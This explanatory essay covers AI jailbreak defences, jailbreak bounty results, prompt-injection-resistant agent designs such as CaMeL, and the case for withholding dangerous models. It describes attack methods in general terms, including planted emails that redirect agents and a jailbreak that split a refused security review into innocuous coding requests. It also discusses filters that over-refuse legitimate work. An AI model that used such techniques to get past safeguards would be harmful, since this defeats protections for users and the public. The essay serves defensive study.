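Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the research, reports more human evidence from a public challenge in February 2025. Over seven days, 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four participants then did, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a jailbreak that Anthropic called borderline universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

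Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and patched the weaknesses those users found. Both points are fair, but participants still found a universal jailbreak within a week, for a modest prize.

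### A cheaper successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, attacked the older design and found it weak against disguised answers and against requests scattered through harmless material. They replaced its pair of classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the request and answer together. The new classifier needed 50% more compute, so they looked for ways to reduce that.

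The largest saving in computation came from a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations. These are the numbers the model computes internally as it writes. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results. In the paper's example, a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate model.

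In the final system, the probe watches every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a separate classifier. The decision then rests on a weighted sum:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Because the probe only flags exchanges for a second check, it can flag too many without annoying users. The probe and the second check together also did better on recorded attacks than either did alone, because their mistakes overlap less than those of two ordinary classifiers.

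The table compares the four designs. A jailbreak is high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
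| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found no jailbreak that got it to answer all eight questions. The fall in cost is certain, but the gain in robustness over the oldest design is less certain because the counts are so small. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, but there would be one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

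Cunningham and colleagues also found that getting past the filters can make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly when no attack was used. Under two of the attacks that had beaten the older classifiers, its score fell to 32.3% and 49%. The gap between those two scores worried the researchers, who expect attackers to find methods that reduce the model's performance less.

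### The price of strictness

A classifier's error rates can look excellent while most of what it blocks is harmless. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A classifier that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others gives these results:

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (1,000) | 990 | 10 |
| Harmless requests (9,999,000) | 99,990 | 9,899,010 |

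Only about one blocked request in a hundred is harmful, because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by almost 10,000 to one, and even a small error rate on the harmless ones produces many mistakes. A company that closed every flagged account would mostly punish honest customers.

If the false positive rate were cut to 0.05%, about 5,000 harmless requests would still be blocked, and roughly one block in six would be correct. At the first prototype's rate of 44%, 4.4 million harmless requests would be blocked.

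The developer can also move the threshold the other way. Suppose a stricter setting catches 999 of the harmful requests but flags 5% of the harmless ones. It stops nine more harmful requests and blocks about 400,000 more harmless ones, or about 44,000 for each additional harmful request stopped. That would be absurd if the nine requests were for phishing emails, but it could be well justified if one of them might lead to a pandemic.

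Average refusal rates also don't show which users are most affected. Sharma and colleagues found that the rise in refusals was more noticeable on chemistry questions. A filter for dangerous biology mostly inconveniences biologists, and one for hacking mostly inconveniences people who defend networks, so stricter filters can reduce safety as well as sales.

### How Anthropic set the balance for Claude Fable 5

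Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards use the successor's two-stage design, in which a probe checks all traffic and a separate classifier checks whatever the probe flags. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic trained the classifiers on examples of prohibited exchanges and attacks from automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts through software tools, because those make large-scale abuse possible. Other classifiers cover biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model, and work on building frontier AI systems.

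To explain where the safety margin falls, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups:

- **Prohibited uses**, such as sabotaging a power or water system, which the classifiers should always block.
- **High-risk dual uses**, such as testing a client's network by breaking into it. The classifiers should block these too, until the company has better ways of knowing who is asking.
- **Low-risk dual uses**, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Many of these requests should go through, but the classifiers still block a large fraction.
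- **Benign uses**, such as debugging, which the classifiers should allow, although they catch some by mistake.

The margin lies mostly in the low-risk group. It helps the defender because a jailbreak that makes a request look only slightly safer may unlock nothing worse than a task in the margin. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then as minor in this sense, including the one that led to that month's suspension. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

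The fallback to Claude Opus 4.8 makes this strictness easier to bear, because a user whose harmless request trips the classifier still gets an answer. An attacker who trips it gets no more than Opus 4.8 would have provided anyway. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) gives the rationale that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. In an Anthropic test that suggests the size of this gap, the model underlying Fable 5, with its safeguards off, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 88.4% of trials, while Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8%. Developers who use Fable 5 through its programming interface get a refusal unless they set up the fallback themselves.

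The figure of fewer than 5% of sessions includes sessions in which the classifiers were right, so it is not a false positive rate. The fallbacks also affect some users more than others. At launch, most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8, so a biologist could encounter the fallback repeatedly and a novelist not at all. Anthropic has since loosened some limits. According to its system card, Fable 5.1 allows some searching for software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 blocked. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page still describes automatic routing to less capable models, but security and life-science teams can apply for adjusted safeguards.

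OpenAI has taken a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it has rated "Critical" for cyber capability. The company combines trained refusals with classifiers, some of which read the model's activations, and with later analysis of traffic. It also monitors users it considers high risk across conversations, which could help detect attackers who split a task into innocent-looking parts. Before the release, OpenAI judged that these measures "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It also expected them to cause more friction than it ultimately wants and warned that they might interrupt legitimate work with no obvious connection to security.

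Better training can sometimes reduce both kinds of error at once. OpenAI reports that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. If that holds up in everyday use, the trade-off in the worked example applies only to one classifier at one point in time, and developers can make it less severe.

### The attacks on Fable 5 before launch

Anthropic expected Fable 5's classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts" and planned to update them quickly if anyone published a universal jailbreak.

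Several groups have tested whether safeguards can be made strong enough. In a public bounty on Opus 4.8, with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, participants made about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak, but they did find two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task. A private bounty on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded. Participants in these bounties could not automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block.

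Anthropic tested its models with an automated attacker that had up to 400 turns to get a model to complete a short hacking task. The attacker could rewind the conversation and break the task into pieces. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Most of the tasks were simple. Anthropic had also used automated attacks to train the classifiers, so an outsider with different methods might do better.

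One external partner tried 30 published jailbreaks on single harmful requests, and Fable 5 complied with none. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute developed their own jailbreak, and within a few hours it got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a cyberattack, but not reliably a whole one. The institute was still working on the jailbreak when Fable 5 launched, and it cautioned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models.

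Another firm, Trajectory Labs, got Opus 4.8 with Fable-style safeguards to exploit a vulnerability in Firefox. The firm had developed the method on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. It found no universal jailbreak.

### What a failed search can show

Whether a test finds a universal jailbreak depends on the defence, but also on who looked, for how long, with what tools and for what reward. The tests of Constitutional Classifiers give reason for caution when none is found. Two months of paid attacks on the prototype produced no universal jailbreak, but the public challenge produced one in a week. The bounty on the third design in the table above also ended without one, but a footnote in Cunningham and colleagues' paper reports that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort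 and automated tools.

A run of failed attacks also cannot show that the success rate is zero. If 2,000 independent attempts all fail, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ 2,000, or one in 670, at the usual 95% confidence level. That bound applies only to further attempts of the same kind, not to an attacker with a new idea.

The search can also have too narrow a target. When Anthropic published the first results, Simon Willison was disappointed that the company had asked only for a single universal jailbreak. He argued that an attack that worked on some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. The paper does report such attacks, but the headline omits that nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions in at least half the detail.

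Defenders of the approach can accept all this and still find the tests informative. When the same automated attacker completes 57% of its tasks against one system and 5% against another, the second system is harder to attack by that method, whatever an ideal attacker could do. Most people who want to misuse a model lack a professional red-teamer's skill and time. Skilled attackers have to keep working while the company watches for repeated blocks and patches what it finds. Anthropic aims to ensure that it and its partners find the major jailbreaks before attackers do.

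This reply is convincing about unskilled attackers but weaker about a skilled one who keeps quiet. Unlike a bounty participant, a criminal has no reason to report a successful attack, so the company's monitoring would have to notice an attack that its classifiers had missed.

The reply is also stronger for biological weapons than for hacking. Building a biological weapon takes many steps, so a partial jailbreak leaves a novice stuck, but a competent criminal may need only one working exploit. Anthropic's draft severity scale accounts for this by letting the company raise the rating of a narrow or unreliable jailbreak if it yields a critical, hard-to-find vulnerability in widely used software.

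## The argument for designing systems that assume a breach

Assuming a breach means planning for the day a safeguard fails. Developers work out what the attacker could do next, how soon anyone would notice and how much of the damage they could repair. Security engineers worked this way long before they had to protect language models.

### From office networks to language models

Companies used to defend their networks mainly at the edge. A firewall kept strangers out, and the computers inside largely trusted one another. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, explains that an attacker who gets past the edge of such a network can move freely from machine to machine. Remote work and cloud services have also left many companies without a clear edge to defend.

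In 2004 the Jericho Forum, a group of security professionals, publicised the idea that a computer's place on the network is a poor reason to trust it. John Kindervag of the research firm Forrester later coined the name "zero trust". A zero-trust system is designed as if an attacker were already inside. It gives each person and program only the access its job requires, and it checks every request, including those from the company's own machines. The NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guidelines* also assume that a breach is inevitable or has probably already happened.

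Designers of a system built around a language model should distrust the model. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. In SQL injection, an attacker types text into a web form, and the database behind the form runs it as a command. Developers can stop this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives its instructions and the material it should work on as one sequence of tokens. David C concludes that developers may never fully mitigate prompt injection in the way they can SQL injection.

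He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that uses its powers on behalf of someone who should not have them. He advises asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools, and limiting that with ordinary software rules that do not depend on the model's judgement.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the company's AI browser, described prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In June 2026, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* extended the company's earlier concession about Fable 5 to the whole industry, saying that Anthropic suspects no provider can currently resist every jailbreak.

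These are expert judgements, not proofs. David C's argument is also about what happens inside a single model, so it leaves open whether developers can rebuild the separation between instructions and data in the software around the model.

### An email assistant under two designs

A user might ask an assistant to summarise the day's unread email, and one message might contain an attacker's instructions to forward the user's tax documents to an outside address.

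In the first design, a single model reads the messages and can search the mailbox, open files and send email to anyone. Its only protection is its training to refuse instructions that arrive in an email. Suppose this training works against 99 attacks in 100. In the other case, the model finds the tax documents and sends them, because the system has no other way to distinguish an attacker's instructions from the user's.

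In the second design, a planning model sees the user's request but none of the email. It writes a plan to fetch the unread messages, have a second model summarise them, and show the summary to the user. Ordinary software carries out the plan. The second model has no tools, and the plan has no step that sends anything. The hostile message can still fool the second model, but the worst result is a false or incomplete summary.

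If 1,000 users receive the hostile message, the first design leaks about ten people's tax documents. The second design protects the documents however often its email-reading model fails. If that model were ten times easier to fool, about a hundred users would get a bad summary, but no documents would leak.

The protection is weaker when the task itself involves sending something. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) analyses one such case, an email and calendar assistant. The table applies that analysis to three requests where the plan fixes the recipient in advance.

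| User's request | What a hostile message can still do | What the plan prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise my unread email | Distort the summary | Sending any email |
| Send today's schedule to my boss | Change the text of that email | Adding a recipient or a second email |
| Send this person the information they asked for | Get private information into the reply | Sending the reply to anyone else |

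The last request is the most dangerous because the user who made it may be the attacker. A fixed plan would then send the stolen information to the recipient that user chose. To prevent this, the system also needs rules about which information may go to whom.

### How CaMeL separates control from data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, combines a fixed plan with such rules. It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to pair a privileged model, which can plan actions, with a quarantined model, which can only process text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

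1. The privileged model reads the user's request, which the system trusts, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program determines which tools run, in what order and under what conditions.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, such as a client's name in an email, the interpreter sends the text to the quarantined model. It stores the answer as a variable, and the privileged model never sees the contents.
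4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it, and tracks which values depend on which others.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the developer's security policies and allows or denies the call.

In the last case in the table, the reply might contain text from a confidential email, labelled so that only the user and two colleagues may read it. The text keeps that label when the quarantined model works it into the reply. If the policy forbids sending private information to people outside the label's list of readers, the interpreter blocks the reply from going to anyone else, however innocent the wording looks.

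#### What the guarantee covers

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the central guarantee, control-flow integrity. The agent's choice and sequence of tool calls must stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the plan runs, but cannot add a branch. If the plan is to book a hotel when its rating is above 4, a false rating can cause a booking but not a bank transfer. The guarantee holds even if an attacker controls everything the quarantined model writes.

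The guarantee does not ensure that the quarantined model's answers are true. Protection also depends on how well someone has written the security policies for the data passed to each tool. A policy that is too loose lets private information out, and one that is too strict blocks legitimate email. The software can also have flaws, and Peters-Gill and colleagues report another group's finding that CaMeL's interpreter sometimes leaves a value marked as trusted even though it depends on an untrusted condition. Better tracking could fix this without changing the design.

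CaMeL checks its policies against one tool call at a time, while the program is running. Some rules concern the whole task, such as one requiring the incident team's approval before anyone cuts a computer off from the network. A CaMeL agent might do an hour of analysis before reaching the forbidden step. *CaMeLoT* adds a check of the entire program before any tool runs. If the program could break a rule, the checker returns an example of how, and the privileged model tries to repair the program.

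### What the separation costs

Researchers often test these defences on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with 35 goals for an attacker. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Later tests support the claim about security but show a larger drop in task performance.

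*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with adaptive attacks. The attacker could see only whether an attempt succeeded and had six rounds to improve the attack. One filter had stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, but let through 28.0% of the adapted attacks. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall. It keeps text that may contain malicious instructions away from the planning model, so it does not have to recognise those instructions in any wording, as a filter does. But it also reduced usefulness more than any other defence on four of the five models.

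Peters-Gill and colleagues rebuilt AgentDojo for teams of agents, in which one agent hands parts of a task to specialists. The table shows each model's attack success rate, measured here as the share of 949 test cases in which the attacker achieved their goal.

| Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
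| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

Most of the improvement came from two older models. GPT-5.5 withstood every attack even without CaMeL, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might succeed against it.

On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance work, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. A developer using CaMeL with GPT-5.5 would therefore give up some usefulness for protection against attacks that this benchmark did not include. That loss is much harder to justify for an agent that compares restaurant menus than for one that can make payments.

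Most of the failures occurred because the privileged model has to write its program before it sees any data. An ordinary agent that finds an unexpected reference in a document can decide to look it up, while a CaMeL agent can only follow paths that its program already contains. The problem is worst for requests like "do everything on my to-do list", where the list itself determines the actions. Ma and colleagues found that such requests are also the most exposed to attack. Fixed attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of these cases, compared with at most 63.9% for more specific requests.

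The few attacks that beat CaMeL in the team experiment all exploited the handover between agents. One agent treated some text as untrusted data, then placed it in a message to a second agent, which treated the whole message as its user's instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed this gap by sending data through a separate channel. After that, no attack succeeded, but the share of maintenance tasks completed fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

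#### Agents that operate a screen

CaMeL is harder to apply to an agent that uses a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model prepare for situations it could not see, such as an unexpected pop-up. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about 5 in AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance with five attempts at each task, and managed 28% on the same tasks with one attempt. It used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

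An attacker who controlled only an advertisement on a web page could still mislead the model that read the screen, and so steer the agent down a branch already in the plan, for example to a malicious website. Two additional checks did not reliably stop this. Policies are little help because the same click action might close a pop-up or delete a file.

### Simpler limits on a fooled model

Developers who cannot accept CaMeL's drawbacks can still limit what a fooled model can do. The oldest method is least privilege, which means giving a program no more access than its task requires. David C recommends a version that came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes someone's text, it should have only that person's privileges. For example, a model reading a stranger's message should not be able to send email from the user's account, because the user would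 not let the stranger do so. OpenAI advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of websites the task does not require. Developers can apply the same principle by limiting outgoing data, which can protect a model's weights as well as a user's files.

Human confirmation lets a person stop a manipulated model before it takes an action that is hard to reverse. Atlas is designed to ask the user before it completes a purchase or sends an email. This works well if the mistake is visible, such as an unfamiliar address. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, that checking an email over a voice interface is difficult, and that even a careful user can miss information hidden in a message. Users might pay more attention to confirmations if there were fewer of them, which is a reason to combine them with limits that make most confirmations unnecessary.

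The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects that OpenAI's comparison between prompt injection and scams shifts responsibility onto users, because people can learn to recognise scams but only OpenAI can repair its agent. The objection is somewhat persuasive against OpenAI's advice to review confirmations carefully and avoid broad instructions. It is less so against access limits that the developer builds in, because those work whether or not the user is paying attention.

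### Detecting an attack and repairing the damage

Logs help a company detect attacks. David C suggests recording enough to spot suspicious activity, which may include all of the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal it before it succeeds. If it does succeed, the company can use the logs to work out which files the attacker took and whom to warn.

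A company that identifies a jailbreaker can close their account, which ends their access until they get another one. Closing accounts is less useful against prompt injection, because the account involved belongs to the victim and the attacker may not be a customer.

The company can also train its defences on the attack. Peng and colleagues proposed this for jailbreaks in 2024 under the name "rapid response". OpenAI now tries to find attacks before outsiders do. It trained a language model to attack the Atlas agent, and let this attacker test ideas in a simulator and see how the agent reasoned and acted. OpenAI expects its attacker to have an advantage over outsiders because they cannot see the agent's reasoning.

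In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead. OpenAI used the attacks it found to train a new version of the agent, which it released to all Atlas users. Retraining protects later users, but it cannot undo what the agent has already done, and it does not guarantee protection against new kinds of attack. In Gray Swan's 2026 test, some prompt injections still succeeded against GPT-6 Astra.

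#### Monitoring across many requests

The provider has to keep past requests and examine them together to catch attackers who split a task into innocent-looking questions or try hundreds of variants of one prompt.

In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) found that judging groups of similar requests together stopped or sharply reduced standard repeated attacks. However, attackers who adapted to this defence could get past it.

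This monitoring reduces honest users' privacy. Anthropic says that keeping Fable 5 data for 30 days "carries real costs for us with customers". A lawyer who discusses a client's case with the model leaves a copy of the conversation on the company's servers for a month, where a hacker, a dishonest employee or a court order might expose it. The provider cannot avoid this by keeping only attackers' data, because it does not know in advance who the attackers are.

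A longer retention period would help the company catch more slow attacks, but it would also expose more of everyone else's conversations. With a 30-day limit, for example, someone who sends one part of a dangerous task every six weeks never has two parts stored at once, unless the company flagged an earlier part and kept it.

The assume-breach rule also applies to the logs. A store of private conversations is an attractive target, so a company should restrict who can read the logs, record each access, and delete the logs on schedule.

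### When the answer itself is the harm

*Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, an explainer from the US policy group ARI, distinguishes between a model that reveals dangerous knowledge and a hijacked agent that acts inside a company's or government's systems. Designing a system to assume a breach is much more effective against the hijacked agent, because the agent needs a tool to send an email or move money, and ordinary software can block the tool from running.

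If a user gets a chat model to explain how to make a weapon, the harm comes from the text itself, which the user has as soon as it appears on the screen. CaMeL cannot prevent this, because it treats the user's request as trusted, and here the user is the attacker. Requiring human confirmation would not help either, because the attacker would confirm.

People who favour this approach reply that a single answer seldom does all the harm. If a weapon takes twenty steps to build and monitoring exposes the attacker after the third, closing the account leaves them with incomplete instructions. Anthropic's strategy for Fable 5 relies partly on such early detection. Keeping a record of requests might also deter some people. ARI describes security as making attacks difficult, expensive and risky, and concedes that layers of safeguards do not raise the risk of punishment. Logs tied to a customer's verified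 identity could raise that risk.

Early detection can even limit the harm from a single answer. If the provider notices that a model has given an attacker a working exploit for a web browser, the provider can tell the browser's developer which flaw to fix. The attacker may use the exploit before the fix is ready, but it loses much of its value once users install the update. A pathogen design has no equivalent remedy, because nobody can protect a whole population the way an update protects a browser's users.

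The reply is therefore reasonable for harms that take many steps or can be repaired, provided the monitoring notices them in time. It fails when one undetected answer can cause a catastrophe. David C accepts that such cases exist, and that a system may not be a good use for a language model if its security cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The Decoder draws that conclusion about agents that handle banking or confidential documents. For a chat model whose answers could help someone kill thousands of people, the same reasoning favours not releasing the model to the public.

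## The argument for withholding a model that can be jailbroken

Making jailbreaks rare and fixing them quickly may not be enough when a single successful jailbreak could lead to thousands of deaths. People who take this view want developers to limit either who can use such a model or what it can do.

The size of the possible loss matters as much as its probability. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $10 billion a year, and a jailbreak could enable an attack that costs $1 trillion. If the chance of such an attack is one in 1,000 a year, the expected annual loss is $1 billion, and release looks worthwhile. If the chance is one in 50, the expected annual loss is $20 billion, which is more than the benefits. A developer cannot learn from jailbreak tests which figure is closer, because the tests measure how often testers succeed, not how many capable people want to cause a catastrophe.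 When the odds are unclear, the best reason to wait is that a developer who withholds a safe model by mistake can release it later, but nobody can take back a weapon design that a model has given out.

Delaying a model's release also does harm, because defenders go without a tool that could find flaws in their own systems, and a rival may soon release an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Developers have therefore mostly tried partial measures, which keep some of the benefit of release.

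### Access for approved users

A developer can limit access to a model, as Anthropic does by offering Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 only to approved partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

Two versions make sense because a professional tester and a criminal can send the same request. Both may want a working exploit, but only the tester has the target owner's permission. A classifier that reads only the conversation cannot check for permission, but a company that has vetted the tester's employer can make a much better guess.

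The need for such a check grew quickly in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that this earlier model, announced on 7 April, was a step up from previous leading models and had improved significantly on simulated multi-step attacks.

According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group first, at the government's request. A staged release gives testers and defenders time with a model before criminals get it, but it only delays the wider risk.

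Vetting also has weaknesses. An approved user can misuse the model or lose control of an account, and a small hospital's security team may only be able to get the stricter version of the model. Limiting access also does not protect the weights from theft.

### Removing the dangerous ability

A jailbreak cannot extract an ability that the model does not have. The Chinese developer Moonshot applied this idea to Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material on cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal reversed about a sixth of the new model's 57.5-point gain.

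One likely reason for the small effect is that hacking draws on general programming skill. A model with that skill can often work out how software might fail, and a developer cannot remove the skill without making the product much less useful.

Filtering may work better where the danger lies in specialised knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text that could help with biological threats out of the training data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. This greatly reduced the models' knowledge of those subjects without making them worse at unrelated tasks. The models also substantially resisted attempts to restore that knowledge, even after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text.

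Qi and colleagues undid safety training with only six weight updates, whereas a model that never learned the dangerous material has to be taught it from the beginning. But O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or found by a search tool. Filtering would therefore hinder a determined attacker who has the right documents less than a novice who relies on the model for all the information.

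### Why open-weight models keep few safeguards

Filtering matters most for open-weight models, because nearly all other safeguards fail once the weights are published. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own computers, leave out the classifiers and train away the refusals. No company sees their requests or can close their account, and the developer cannot force a fix onto copies people already have.

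Attackers may not need to retrain the model. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from a Chinese developer known for open-weight models. Attackers with little skill got past its built-in safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested, including biological and chemical weapons. A public jailbreak for the previous model worked without changes.

The argument for withholding is therefore stronger for a model's weights than for a chat service. A company that hosts the model can start with strict limits and loosen them, or shut the service down if something goes wrong. A company that publishes the weights gives up both options. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The abilities that remained after the filtering are now available to anyone with enough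 computing power to run the model.

Publishing a model's weights also has benefits, because outside researchers can study the model closely and users can keep private data on their own machines. For a model that could not help much with a catastrophe, these benefits may easily outweigh the harm from added misuse.

### The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026

The US government briefly forced Anthropic to withhold a released model because of a jailbreak. The company had launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, and researchers at Amazon soon reported that they could get past Fable 5's safeguards.

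Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, reviewed the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. According to her account, quoted in Willison (2026), the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review this code for security issues but responded to a more ordinary programming request. The researchers then turned its output by hand, in several steps, into scripts that test the repairs. According to Anthropic, the model identified a number of vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one.

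Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the matter with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials, and President Trump approved their decision to cut off access. This account comes from the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. According to an Axios report reposted by PixelMind AI, at least five other companies also raised concerns with the administration.

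On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring an export licence to share either model with any foreign national anywhere in the world, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

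Anthropic then reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier against the reported technique. On 26 June, the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

#### What the government was worried about

According to Tech Policy Press, the government was concerned that a jailbreak might let criminals use Fable 5 for cyberattacks. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific reasons, and said on the day that it had received only verbal evidence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government had not published the order.

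Two other reported reasons would help explain the decision. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Unnamed sources told Semafor that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic's Fable 5* relays both claims and adds that the basis for the suspicion was unclear.

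If Sacks is right, the government acted partly because a company would not respond to a warning. That is a more reasonable ground for intervening than a jailbreak alone. The suspicion about China would explain the hurry, but would not show that the group had obtained anything it could not have got from another model.

#### Whether the standard would stop every release

Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users. It said that applying this standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but said the process should be transparent and based on law and technical facts.

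A rule against releasing any model that can be jailbroken would exclude every leading model that the UK AI Security Institute has tested. But it is not clear that the government was applying such a rule. A narrower rule, requiring developers to promptly fix reported weaknesses in models that are unusually good at hacking, would not affect most releases.

Someone who favours withholding could also accept that halting releases might be the right policy if every leading model could help cause a catastrophe and testers can jailbreak all of them. So Anthropic also has to argue that this jailbreak gave attackers little of value.

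In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all identified the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified in the Amazon report. Every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

The Amazon test could not have revealed much about those abilities, because many models can find flaws that are already public. Anthropic's comparison covers only what the researchers obtained, and a more ambitious attacker might have succeeded with the same technique on harder flaws.

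#### Outside judgements

Moussouris thought the government had overreacted. She told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask, and that models must answer them for defenders to keep up with attackers. Fortune (2026) reports that she thought the jailbreak was easy but believed Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk. Willison agreed, arguing that security flaws are the most important bugs for a coding model to fix. Moussouris's opinion is more informative than most because she had seen the report, although Anthropic chose her to review it.

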